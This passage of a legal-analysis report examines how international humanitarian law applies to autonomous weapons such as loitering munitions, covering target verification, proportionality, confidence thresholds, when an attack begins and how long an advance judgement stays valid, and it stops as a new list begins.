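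The United States has tried to explain how a commander can comply with the law without knowing the targets when activating a weapon. Its examples include an active protection system, which shoots down projectiles aimed at a vehicle or a position, and a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. To comply with distinction, the commander must intend to attack "potential military objectives", and the weapon must engage them reliably. To comply with proportionality, the commander compares the risk to civilians from activating the weapon with the expected advantage. Rounds that destroy themselves in flight, warnings to civilian aircraft and monitoring can reduce the risk. The United States adds that a weapon able to find and attack enemy forces in an area could be more discriminate than a marked minefield or artillery fire, in which case an attacker might have to use it as a precaution.

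These examples make the problem look easier than it is. A protection system reacts to projectiles that are already flying towards it. An anti-tank mine explodes where soldiers laid it, so the commander knows the place even without knowing which tank will set it off. A commander who launches Harpy knows neither which radar it will strike nor where. Mines are also an awkward precedent because, according to the ICRC (2026), states restricted them in response to their indiscriminate effects.

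Crootof's test also differs from the American one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the search area contains ten radars, and the munition is equally likely to find any one of them. Nine are in open country, where a strike would harm no civilians. The tenth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill twenty people. The expected harm is therefore two deaths. Suppose also that a reasonable commander would accept two deaths, but not twenty, to destroy a radar.

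The launch fails Crootof's test because one of the possible strikes would be unlawful. It might pass the American test because the average risk from activating the weapon is acceptable. Crootof's test is better, although a defender of the average could point out that commanders always deal in probabilities. A commander who orders the bombing of a command post may have to allow for a one-in-ten chance that twenty civilians are inside, but only after doing what is feasible to find out who is there. Most of the uncertainty about the radars would disappear if someone looked at the surroundings once the munition found one, but the commander has chosen a weapon that strikes without anyone looking.

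Sari raises a difficulty for both tests. The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so the target must be verified first. If nobody can fully verify the target at activation, nobody can complete the proportionality assessment then either. This objection matters little when the munition is searching an empty desert, but it is serious wherever the harm depends on which radar the munition finds.

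### Amoroso's objection

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari, goes further and denies that anyone can settle proportionality once and for all before launch. His *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy* (2017) criticises an article that Schmitt wrote alone and on which *Out of the Loop* partly draws. Schmitt had suggested that commanders could program a weapon with an acceptable level of civilian harm for each type of target. Amoroso calls this an oversimplification, because an attack must remain proportionate throughout its execution. Circumstances may change after launch, so someone or something has to keep adjusting the acceptable level.

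He then presents defenders with a dilemma about who makes the adjustments in real time. If human operators make them, the weapon is arguably under meaningful human control and hardly counts as autonomous. If the weapon makes them itself, it needs far more sophisticated software than Schmitt describes.

On this reasoning, advance calculation suits planned missions by weapons that do not loiter. The calculation needs very little adjustment during a ninety-second flight, but over two hours both the number of civilians nearby and the value of the target can change. Amoroso also concedes that distinction and proportionality pose no obstacle where there are no civilians, as with a warship on the high seas, although the ban on attacking the wounded and those who surrender still applies. Similarly, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) find it "deeply problematic" to leave a weapon without human restraint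 after deployment, especially among civilians, but accept that milder forms of control may be enough for certain defensive systems and very limited environments.

Schmitt and Thurnher's article does not respond to Amoroso, but it contains several possible answers. One is that operators could change the settings by remote link during the mission, for instance when they learn that displaced civilians have entered the area. This accepts half of the dilemma, since the advance judgement is then no longer enough and a human has to stay involved. It also fits poorly with one of their main arguments for autonomy, which is that an enemy can jam the link between an unmanned weapon and its operator. Operators would therefore be least able to change the settings where autonomy is most useful. Schmitt and Thurnher recognise part of this problem and say that commanders who expect jamming, or who send a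 weapon under water, should treat launch as probably their last chance to judge.

Another answer is to set the accepted harm so low that it stays reasonable throughout the mission and nobody needs to adjust it. If even that level would be too high, the commander does not launch. This works well when a target becomes less valuable, but it does not account for civilians who arrive unexpectedly unless the weapon can detect them.

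Crootof answers by giving up the most difficult missions. As a general rule, she would not authorise long-range unsupervised missions, missions in unknown territory, or any other use in which the weapon might respond unpredictably and break the proportionality rule. This is the most convincing reply, but it concedes a lot. It would rule out a two-hour search over a populated district, though it could allow the same search over an empty desert.

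Schmitt and Thurnher also expect that software will eventually adjust the accepted level of harm by itself, for example raising it when the weapon finds a group of tanks instead of one. Humans would still write the rules for the adjustment. But the weapon would be working out what a target was worth in circumstances that no person had assessed, so it would be hard to say that it was only executing a commander's decision. Anyone defending such a weapon would have to argue that it can make this part of the assessment well enough.

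## The view that a machine may make the assessment if it is good enough

Some lawyers argue this, at least about target verification. They read Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as a list of things an attacker must get done, and find nothing in it that requires a human to carry out the individual steps. In their view, a commander may use a weapon that verifies its own targets if it does so to the standard the law sets for people. They can accept that the weapon makes part of the assessment, because their argument doesn't depend on the claim that it only executes a commander's decision.

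### What Article 57 says about who does the work

McFarland (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, found no explicit requirement that a human, rather than software, complete the steps of a targeting process. Sari quotes him with approval and takes the view that Article 57 addresses people but leaves them free to choose their instruments. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules prescribe an analysis, and that autonomous weapons may one day complete it at least as well as people do.

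Writers who hold this view differ in how far they take it. In *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025), Boothby, as quoted by Sari, calls Article 57(2) "agnostic" about whether a human or something else takes the precautions, because the provision uses the passive. He adds that if a weapon determines what to attack, and no human could ensure compliance beforehand, the weapon has to make the legal determinations. The grammatical argument is weaker than it looks, because although Article 57(2) begins by saying that precautions "shall be taken", the next line gives the duty to verify to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The argument works better for the duty to cancel an attack, because the text doesn't specify who must carry it out.

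Robert Frau goes furthest, maintaining in a 2018 article cited by Sari that no rule of international law prohibits non-human actors from taking the decision to attack. Sari also takes from him the point that the French text, which speaks of "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", isn't confined to natural persons, unlike the English and Spanish versions. This is weak evidence because the French words also fit human beings, and when the authentic versions of a treaty differ, interpreters look for the meaning that reconciles them.

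Sari doesn't need Frau's conclusion, because he leaves the duty with the planners and lets the machine do only some of the work. McFarland takes a similar view. His chapter on targeting rejects the idea that an autonomous attack could involve no humans, and goes through a six-step targeting process to show what people and systems each contribute. Westphal, in a review also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, reports McFarland's main conclusion that the law "presents no impenetrable barriers" to developing and using these weapons.

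Tomasz Zurek and Tom van Engers, who approach the question from computing, say in a 2026 chapter, also quoted by Sari, that the issue is the quality of the decision-making process, not the delegation of the evaluation to a machine. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) had already sketched a control framework to keep a device within the targeting rules, including the legal tests it would run and the variables it would need. But the targeting system they describe is hypothetical, and such a framework can show how to organise the checks without showing that any machine would pass them.

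The philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh objects that people logically cannot delegate respect for legal norms to a machine, whatever the machine can know. He is right if he means that people cannot delegate the duty itself, and Sari would agree. But that doesn't mean they must carry out every operation involved in fulfilling it themselves.

A more awkward objection is that software differs from the human staff it is compared with. A commander who relies on an intelligence analyst relies on someone who is also bound by the law and can say that something looks wrong. If the commander relies on software instead, there may be nobody bound by the law who considers the particular target. Jensen quotes the Japanese scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who replies to critics that the law's human-centred paradigm is merely a product of history. That may be true, but it means the existing rules were developed around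 human decision-makers. Negotiators in the 1970s had little reason to reserve for humans a task that they expected only humans to perform. Article 57's silence on whether a human must do this is therefore weak evidence for either side, and the argument has to be settled by whether machines can make the assessment well enough.

### The four parts of target verification

Article 57(2)(a)(i) uses a single verb, "verify". Sari argues that it covers four activities, which different people can perform at different times.

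The attacker has to **gather information** about the object and, where its status depends on how the enemy uses it, about the wider situation. The ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft treaty mentions reconnaissance by human or technical means, so this part of the duty has allowed for instruments from the start. The same commentary treats an attack as barred when the attacker has no information about whether a military objective exists or where it is. This raises a problem for Harpy, which an operator can launch without knowing where any radar is. A defender could answer that the munition gets the missing information before it strikes, but this already assumes that a machine may perform part of the duty.

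The attacker must also judge how reliable the information is. The first precaution in the American manual's list is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information used to classify a target. The Danish manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. Expert guidance on air and missile warfare adds that the enemy may be spreading disinformation.

**Legal characterisation** means deciding whether the target meets the definition of a military objective and whether any rule nevertheless protects it. The provision expressly states only this part.

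The remaining step is **individuation**, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the earlier steps concerned. A lawyer can be right that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives even when the object in front of the sensor is a lorry. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia insisted on something similar in the 2009 appeal of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević. His defence had tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and the judges answered that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case.

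NATO already spreads these activities over many people. Analysts collect information and test its quality. A headquarters then validates the target from a folder of intelligence, possibly weeks before the strike. Just before firing, the crew makes a "positive identification", which matches the target in the folder to an actual object and may depend on electronic equipment as well as eyesight. Sari concludes that no single stage fulfils the whole duty. It is therefore reasonable to ask which parts a machine could take over, although in NATO's process a person is still responsible for the last one.

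### Two weapons compared

Sari applies the four parts to two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. One is based on Harpy, the radar-hunting munition described at the start of this report, and the other on the SPICE-250, a Rafael guided bomb whose software recognises targets in images from its sensor.

According to Rafael, the pilot normally selects a type of target and allocates a particular target to each bomb. The user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that can't find its target may attack something else, and the company has mentioned that automatic selection of a secondary target could be added later. Sari imagines a wider mission in which a system of the same kind searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose locations nobody knows at launch.

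| Task | Harpy | System modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of hostile radar signals; the munition senses emissions in its area | People set up the target profiles; the weapon searches the area and detects candidates |
| Judging reliability | People set the required level of certainty; the munition compares each signal with the library | People set the required level of certainty; the weapon compares each object with several learned profiles |
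| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Individuation | The munition, by the hostile signal itself, immediately before striking | The weapon, by learned features; it tracks the object and confirms the match before impact |
| Choosing among several lawful targets | No ranking in the mission described | People set the criteria; the weapon ranks the objects and divides the attack among them |

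People make the legal characterisation in both columns, but the two weapons differ in how firmly that decision is connected to the object each one hits.

With Harpy, the connection is direct, because the munition looks for the emission that defines the class of target. But a stored signal may identify a model of radar without showing who operates it, a complication Sari doesn't discuss. This matters if both armies have bought the same model. Harpy also relies on only one kind of evidence, and a Danish targeteer would want more than one.

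### Why learned features weaken the link

A system that recognises objects in images usually has no written definition of a self-propelled gun. Developers typically train it on many labelled pictures, and training finds the combination of shapes and textures that best separates the guns from everything else. Nobody chooses that combination, and often nobody can say exactly what it is. The human has decided that self-propelled guns are military objectives, but the weapon tests whether an object resembles the pictures labelled as such guns.

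Lawyers call such features proxies because they stand in for the ones that matter legally. Suppose most of the training pictures show a long raised barrel above a pair of tracks. A drilling rig in a quarry also has tracks and a long raised arm. If the weapon attacks the rig, neither the lawyer who approved self-propelled artillery as a target nor the commander who relied on that advice made a mistake. The error arose between their decision and the strike, in a step that neither could inspect. With Harpy, this step is a comparison with a signal that engineers can write down and examine.

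Sari treats this as a question of reliability, which depends on how well the proxy tracks the legal category. That seems right, because testers can measure how often the weapon confuses drilling rigs with guns. But results from a test range may not hold in a country with different farm machinery, in snow, or against an enemy who has started covering its guns with branches. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that formal methods and simulations can only partly assess such systems. This is a bigger problem for the present view than for the ICRC's, because the present view makes legality depend on performance and so needs good evidence of it.

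Harpy strikes as soon as it has a match, but the other system has to track its target while it ranks the alternatives and approaches. The vehicle may disappear behind a barn before the weapon arrives. The Norwegian manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. A weapon could follow the same rule by discarding its earlier classification and classifying whatever emerges from behind the barn from scratch. Software might well apply this rule more consistently than a tired soldier.

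It also matters whether the weapon can adjust its own target profile. Rafael says the SPICE-250 learns the characteristics of a target before the strike. If the profile then stays fixed, people can test it and decide whether to trust it, even if they can't explain it. Sari is more worried about a system that alters the profile or the required certainty by itself, because it is then harder to tell whether the system is applying a legal characterisation or making a new one.

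Suppose the enemy camouflages its guns and the weapon finds fewer matches than predicted. It then gives less weight to the barrel and starts to accept any large tracked vehicle parked under netting. The commander approved attacks on self-propelled artillery, but no human has assessed this wider class, which could include a farmer's harvester. The earlier tests don't apply either, because they measured a profile that the weapon no longer uses. Jensen expressly includes weapons that use machine learning to adjust their decision-making, and thinks the law can accommodate them. But to meet his standard, someone would have to show that each adjusted version still performs the required analysis, which is hardly possible during a mission. It is therefore safer to read this view as permitting only a fixed profile.

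### Turning doubt into a number

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Sari offers a confidence threshold as a way to carry out these rules. The software scores how well each detected object fits the profile, and the weapon holds fire if the score is below a level people set in advance. Whether the level is high enough is then a question about the quality of the system. Sari would ask whether a reasonable commander would accept that level in the circumstances.

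Damian Copeland reads words such as "doubt" as references to human thought. According to Sari, he concludes that a state may require, as a matter of law, that humans perform or directly control the functions these rules govern. His clearest case is Article 52(3). Even people who favour wide use of AI recognise that the vocabulary is a problem. Slides presenting Boothby's book, published by ISMLLW (2025), a society for military law, list the meaning of "think", "confidence" and "belief" among their closing points.

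Copeland's argument about words is not very strong. The presumption exists to protect civilians, and a civilian is equally safe whether a gunner's doubt or a low confidence score prevents the shot. But his example is a good one, because the doubt in Article 52(3) concerns what the enemy is using a building for. A weapon may classify a building as a school with 99 per cent confidence and have no information about whether soldiers are inside. Sari's threshold therefore works for objects that are military by nature, where the uncertainty is about what the object is, but does little for objects that become targets through their use.

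Even for a gun or a radar, a score is not the same thing as the probability that the target is lawful. That probability also depends on how many similar civilian objects are around. Take a hypothetical system that, at its chosen threshold, recognises 95 per cent of self-propelled guns and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian tracked vehicles for guns:

- In an area with 20 guns and 20 such civilian vehicles, it would on average match 19 guns and 0.2 civilian vehicles. About 99 per cent of its matches would be correct.
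- In an area with 5 guns and 500 civilian vehicles, it would match 4.75 guns and 5 civilian vehicles. About 49 per cent would be correct.

The weapon and its setting are the same in both areas. Norway's test requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, so it would allow an attack on a match in the first area and forbid one in the second. The threshold therefore can't depend on the weapon alone, and whoever sets it must know something about the area.

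Choosing a threshold for doubt is also a problem. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, attackers must seek more information even if they have only slight doubt, while under the British manual a civilian gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Commanders can work with such phrases, but software needs a numerical value. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that using AI will make relatively indeterminate parts of targeting law more objective. If that happens, engineers and procurement officials may settle a disagreement that states have left open.

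The choice is even harder under Sari's own standard, which varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. In a simple illustration, which no rule of law prescribes, destroying a real target has value *B* and hitting a wrong one does harm *C*. An attack with probability *p* of being right does more good than harm on average only if *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the harm is nine times the value, the weapon must be more than 90 per cent certain, and if it is 99 times the value, more than 99 per cent.

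The arithmetic is simple, but somebody has to judge how bad the mistake would be, and that judgment changes when the suspected gun is next to a bus station. A single fixed setting follows Sari's standard only if people choose it for the worst case in the area. If the weapon changes the setting as it flies, it has to weigh military value against civilian lives, which is close to a proportionality assessment and far more than matching an image. The cautious setting is more defensible, although the weapon will miss some lawful targets.

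### When a human must do the checking

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so a machine that reaches an acceptable standard is not always enough. Even Sari requires people to do whatever part of the verification they can feasibly do better than the machine, other things being equal. In an earlier book, Boothby similarly wrote that an attacker who could fulfil the duty with a manned mission, but not with an autonomous one, should send the manned mission. Although his legal reading is permissive, he thought that, for the foreseeable future, weapons making their own attack decisions were unlikely to satisfy the targeting rules except in unusual places without civilians.

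The weapon must therefore verify targets well enough in absolute terms, and the attacker must have no feasible human check that would do better. A machine that outperforms the average soldier might still fail the second requirement, because the machine and a soldier who looks at its image before it strikes may do better together than either would alone.

Sari makes an exception for delay, because human involvement can slow an attack until almost no military advantage is left. Where the operational disadvantage of involving a human clearly outweighs the extra protection, he would allow a system to perform all four parts of verification, provided that it can meet the threshold of doubt and that the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians. Amoroso, whom Sari cites as taking the opposite view, has argued that the duty always requires human involvement.

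The reference to all four parts goes further than Sari's own examples. In both of his configurations, people complete the legal characterisation before launch, without time pressure. He also thinks it is currently unrealistic for a deployed weapon to run the whole targeting process. A need for speed can justify letting a machine confirm that an object is a radar, but it is hard to see how it could justify letting the machine decide what kinds of thing are lawful to attack, since people can nearly always do that beforehand.

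A larger worry is that the exception could cover almost any attack. Armed forces want autonomous weapons largely because people are slow, so they could nearly always claim that a human check would put them at a disadvantage. Human Rights Watch reports that armed forces already use AI to attack so quickly, and on such a scale, that they may have little or no chance to take meaningful precautions. If speed made precautions infeasible, and the law required only feasible precautions, armed forces could reduce their legal duties by attacking faster.

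How far this worry is justified depends on where the delay comes from, as hypothetical cases show. If a missile is ten seconds from a ship, waiting for a human check would probably mean losing the ship, and the crew would learn almost nothing new from it, so the exception plainly applies. If a mobile rocket launcher will stay in place for ten minutes and an operator can examine the weapon's image in thirty seconds, the attacker will still have the advantage after the check. The attacker must therefore make the check, even though it delays the attack.

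Suppose that an army launches 200 munitions at once and has ten operators to examine their images. At thirty seconds per image, the last checks finish after ten minutes, and by then many of the launchers have gone. Each check is easy, and the delay exists only because the army bought more weapons than its staff can supervise. What is feasible depends partly on the resources available, so the army can argue that checking every image was not feasible. But if the law accepted that argument without qualification, a state could reduce its duties by hiring fewer operators.

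Sari's wording excludes the trivial delays, because he requires a disadvantage that manifestly outweighs the protection, and he would weigh humanitarian and military considerations against each other. His wording doesn't clearly exclude delays that the attacker has created. One remedy comes from Kimberley Trapp, an international lawyer whom he cites on a different point. She infers from the Protocol that states must develop the information-gathering capabilities that their resources allow. On that reasoning, a state rich enough to buy 200 munitions would have to pay for enough people to check their targets, or launch fewer at a time.

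With this addition, the exception stays narrow and the view is coherent. It would allow Harpy to confirm a radar in empty country. It would also allow a system with learned features to identify artillery, if tests in similar conditions had shown that it rarely confuses guns with civilian machinery and if nobody could look at the image in time. Without the addition, the attacker's own choices about equipment and staff would largely determine what is feasible, and Article 57 would restrain autonomous weapons least where armies use the most of them.

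## When an attack begins and how long an advance judgement holds

All three views accept that an attacker must make the legal assessments for each attack. They disagree about what counts as one attack when a weapon flies for two hours and may strike several times after a single human act. If the whole deployment is one attack, an operator who judged it correctly at launch may have little left to assess. If each strike is a separate attack, someone or something must be satisfied that each one is lawful, either at launch or just before the weapon strikes.

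Jonathan Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) calls "attack" the basic unit of reference for many targeting obligations. In a book that Sari cites, Kwik traces much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons are lawful to different understandings of how much one attack includes. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I counts any violent act against the enemy as an attack, even one in defence. A strike by an autonomous weapon clearly fits this definition, but the definition doesn't settle when an attack starts or ends, or how many strikes it can contain.

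### Two attacks or thirteen

The Asser Institute (2024), the research centre where Kwik works, uses a hypothetical example to show how widely the count of attacks can vary. At noon, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock, the commander sends the same weapon against four tanks guarding a city's main roads, and it fires six shots.

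| What counts as one attack | Attacks that day | What the commander must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 | Every firing, including a second shot at the same tank |
| All shots at the same target | 8 | Each tank and its surroundings |
| Strikes close together in time and space (Kwik's proposal) | 5 | Each cluster of strikes |
| Each activation | 2 | Each deployment as a whole |

Kwik counts five attacks, presumably one on the platoon, whose tanks were together, and one on each of the four tanks on separate roads. A very broad reading would go further and treat all strikes on targets that share a characteristic as one attack.

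If each shot were an attack and needed its own human judgement, nobody could use an autonomous weapon. Treating each activation as one attack would let a single judgement cover strikes in very different surroundings. Kwik wants a middle course that balances humanitarian and military interests. His test makes sense because one judgement can cover strikes that share the same facts, as strikes close together in time and space usually do. Four tanks at four road junctions, however, may have different surroundings and so need separate judgements.

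But the test is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. If the platoon had scattered before the weapon arrived, the noon deployment might have become four attacks, and the commander would not have known this when activating the weapon. A commander who must make one judgement per attack needs to know in advance how many attacks there will be. With a weapon that searches for its targets, the commander can be sure of the number only by limiting how far apart the strikes can be.

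### Launch, search or strike

The start of an attack is as uncertain as its size. Suppose the munition in the radar case takes off at noon, reaches its search area at 12.20, and at 1.30 detects a radar and dives.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, set out two ways to decide when this attack began. One is to find the moment when a person or object becomes directly endangered. That could be 1.30, when the munition selects the radar, or an instant earlier, when it identifies the signal as a possible target. It could also be 12.20, when the munition starts comparing signals with its library, because anything in the area that might match is at risk from then on.

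The other way is to look for the human act that triggers the attack. A 1996 protocol on mines treats placing a mine much as the general law treats attacking, and Boulanin and colleagues think that activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine. On that view, the attack would begin at noon. They allow a possible exception for weapons, such as Harpy, that people activate elsewhere and that begin searching only on arrival.

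The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack but holds that they all begin at activation, the moment when the weapon no longer needs human input. It bases this on the protocol on mines and on the principle that humans must make the legal assessments, which they can do only before activation. The principle won't persuade Sari, because he disputes that humans must make every assessment. The comparison with mines is a stronger argument, but lawyers can use it for either side. According to Sari, Diego Mauri uses the discussion of mine-laying in the commentary on the Protocol to argue that a weapon attacks when it releases force against a selected target.

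The United States has not committed to one view of what counts as an attack. In its 2019 working paper, which Boulanin and colleagues quote, it suggested that activating a weapon might not be an attack and that a single firing might be only part of one.

On the ICRC's answer, the attack begins at noon. The operator's heaviest obligations apply then, because the operator may not launch in the hope that someone will resolve doubtful cases later. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack also applies throughout the flight. If the attack instead begins at 1.30, it lasts only seconds, and the operator may by then have no contact with the munition.

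Even if the attack begins later, the operator still has duties at noon. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, IHL also governs what people do before an attack, including planning it and deciding on it. A state could not defend a reckless launch merely by arguing that the attack had not yet begun. The choice of starting point therefore has less effect on whether the operator must consider civilians at noon than on whether that assessment can be final.

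Under the ICRC's definition of activation, designers could shorten the interval between judgement and strike without giving anyone control over the strike itself. If the munition could not begin its search until the operator sent a signal when it arrived, activation would move from noon to 12.20, and the operator could use twenty minutes of newer information.

When an attack ends matters because a new attack presumably requires new assessments, while a suspended one may not. An attack might end when the weapon shuts down, runs out of munitions or stops searching. If an operator pauses the search while a column of refugees passes and restarts it fifteen minutes later, lawyers could call this one attack or two. An operator who adds a new type of radar to the library while the weapon is in flight has probably started another attack. The safest course is to make a fresh assessment in both cases,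 because the refugees may still be nearby and the original judgement did not cover the new type of radar.

### Whether proportionality can wait for a target

Sari accepts that the commander has duties before launch. But he argues that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has chosen a target, because nobody can complete the assessment without knowing what the target is. He says the same of the duty to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and of the duty to choose, among similar targets, the one whose attack would least endanger civilians.

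The Protocol's wording makes this difficult to accept for proportionality. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires attackers to "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm. The rule therefore concerns a decision and a forecast, and people can make forecasts about targets they have not yet identified. Suppose a commander sends twenty munitions to search for radars in a crowded city and expects hundreds of deaths. It would be strange if the proportionality rule did not apply until the first munition found a radar. Other rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, would probably forbid the launch, but it is so objectionable because of the number of deaths expected.

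The choice of weapon raises a similar problem. The commander chooses the munition long before it finds its radar at 1.30. A duty to choose the right weapon has to apply while the commander can still choose, even if some relevant facts aren't yet known. Sari may accept this, since he says only that people cannot perform the duty *in full* at that stage.

His argument is stronger against the idea that the assessment ends at launch. A forecast about whatever radar the munition may find is less informative than an assessment of the radar it has found, and an attacker who can feasibly get that assessment should not settle for the forecast. The most convincing position combines the two and requires the commander to judge proportionality at activation, based on what may happen, and then to provide for what the weapon actually finds. The ICRC accepts much of this, because it wants users to keep collecting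 information during an attack where feasible.

### When several strikes share one military advantage

A dispute about proportionality that long predates autonomous weapons complicates matters further. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that the military advantage must be assessed from the attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The American manual takes a similar approach. Without some version of this idea, commanders could hardly justify a feint or the first strike in a series, since either may achieve little by itself.

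Almost any strike looks worthwhile if its advantage is victory in the war, so the ICRC insists that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. When an autonomous weapon may strike several times, it matters how the strikes are related, for example whether they are meant to destroy a single composite military objective. The ICRC therefore lets a commander value each radar in an air-defence system by its contribution to breaking the whole system, but the commander must still judge whether each strike is proportionate.

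"Attack" here can mean a single engagement or the larger attack it is part of. Each engagement has to be lawful, even when its value comes from the larger attack. The ICRC's position is consistent as long as nobody uses the larger attack to excuse an unlawful strike within it.

The details matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Six radars guard a corridor that bombers want to use, and the corridor is safe only if all six are destroyed. Suppose a reasonable commander would accept six expected civilian deaths to open the corridor, but none to destroy one radar alone, because neighbouring radars would cover the gap. Five of the radars are in open country, but a strike on the sixth would kill five civilians.

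If the commander divides the value of the corridor equally, each radar justifies one death, and the strike on the sixth is unlawful. But if the other five are certain to be destroyed, opening the corridor depends on destroying the sixth, so that strike is worth the whole corridor and might be lawful. The ICRC's formula, under which each strike's advantage is assessed in light of the whole, does not clearly support either calculation. With either one, the commander must count the value of the corridor only once. Otherwise the commander could accept six deaths at each radar, or thirty-six in all, for an objective that justifies six. So anyone who combines the advantage of several strikes should also add up the harm.

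This kind of judgement is less reliable when the weapons are autonomous. If two of the munitions fail, the corridor stays closed and the strike on the sixth radar kills five people for almost no military advantage. A commander using piloted aircraft can leave that radar until the other five are out of action. A munition that attacks the first radar it detects will not follow this order unless it has been given the means to do so. The shared advantage allows the commander to accept more civilian harm at launch, but it also makes the judgement depend on the outcome of the other strikes.

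Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol also forbids attackers to treat clearly separate military objectives in a town, or a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective and bombard the area. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether this rule prevents an autonomous weapon from being programmed to attack several distinct targets in one mission without new authorisation, or allows it if the targets belong to a larger, coherent objective. The ICRC's radar example fits the more permissive reading, but even if two radars serve a common purpose, the streets between them are not part of the target.

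### How quickly an advance judgement goes out of date

Even if everyone agreed that the assessment must be made at activation, it would remain unclear how early a user may activate the weapon. According to Boulanin and colleagues, states had not yet taken detailed positions on how far ahead an assessment may be made, when a user may assume that it still holds, or when someone must make a new one. In 2020, the chair of the Geneva talks noted that human judgement had to be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. The prevailing opinion was that how close it must be depends on the surroundings. The more changeable they are, and the more likely civilians are to be there, the closer the assessment must be to the use of force.

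Suppose surveillance shows at launch that a search area contains no civilians, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of civilians entering it in any ten-minute period. If the periods are independent, the probability that no civilians have entered after *n* periods is 0.98 to the power of *n*. The right-hand column shows this probability for an area twice as large, assuming that civilians are equally likely to enter each half.

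| Time since the last look | Chance that nobody has entered | The same for twice the area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 89% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 78% | 62% |
| 6 hours | 48% | 23% |

The finding that no civilians are present has a 78 per cent chance of still being true after two hours, but after six hours it is slightly more likely to be false than true. A commander who wants to be 95 per cent sure can rely on it for only about 25 minutes. Doubling the area has the same effect as doubling the time, which fits the ICRC's warning that changes become more likely as an operation lasts longer and covers more ground. If a new check again finds no civilians, the time is counted from that check, so hourly checks with the same result would keep the probability from falling below 89 per cent.

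These figures differ from the probability of killing someone, because people who enter the area may leave again or stay far from any radar. The assumption of a constant rate is also unrealistic in inhabited places, because civilians tend to move together. A road may be empty all night and full at seven in the morning, or fill within minutes when shelling starts in the next town. The model therefore works best in deserts and on the open sea, where it is least needed because few civilians are present.

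The ICRC requires users to account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. If there is a 22 per cent chance that civilians will arrive, their arrival is foreseeable. The commander must therefore ask whether the attack would still be lawful if people came, and cannot justify a two-hour search by saying that the area was empty at launch. The finding that the area is empty can go out of date during the search, but a legal judgement that already allows for new arrivals remains sound until something happens that it did not allow for.

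Some states and experts would not let any judgement stand for so long, because they read the duty of constant care as requiring the assessment to continue while the weapon is operating. Others reply that attackers need only take the precautions that are feasible at the time. Boulanin and colleagues observe that this reply leaves it unclear whether "the time" is when the weapon is activated or when it reaches its target area. The reply therefore raises the same disagreement about when an attack begins.

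### Why policing is a harder case

The ICRC's paper does not cover law enforcement, which soldiers may also have to carry out during an armed conflict, for instance when they control a riot in occupied territory. Human rights law governs law enforcement and leaves far less room for advance judgement than international humanitarian law does.

In war, an attacker may target enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, even if asleep, unless they have surrendered or are wounded or otherwise out of action. A commander can therefore make an important judgement about a whole class of targets beforehand. Police officers, by contrast, may not shoot people for belonging to a class. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), they may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. They must normally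 also identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time to respond.

Whether the use of force is lawful therefore depends on one person's conduct at one moment. Suppose a police force programs a weapon to shoot anyone who climbs a prison fence with a gun. The person may drop the gun, freeze at a shout or turn out to be a guard. Any of these would make the shot unlawful, and nobody can know about them when the weapon is activated. Even a ten-minute interval between activation and firing, which might be acceptable when the target is a radar in the desert, is far too long if the threat can disappear in a second.

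The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a related problem in *McCann and Others v the United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the suspects could set off a car bomb at the press of a button, but none of the suspects was carrying a detonator and the car contained no bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

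The case shows the danger of advance judgements, and that people at the scene do not always correct them. Soldiers saw the suspects and still acted on what they had been told, which is all an autonomous weapon would have had to act on. In policing, advance judgement might be acceptable against an object, such as an unmanned drone approaching an airport, but it is very hard to see how it could ever be enough against people.

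### Three ways to comply after activation

If some assessments fall due after activation, the people who planned the attack need a way to carry them out. Sari finds three:

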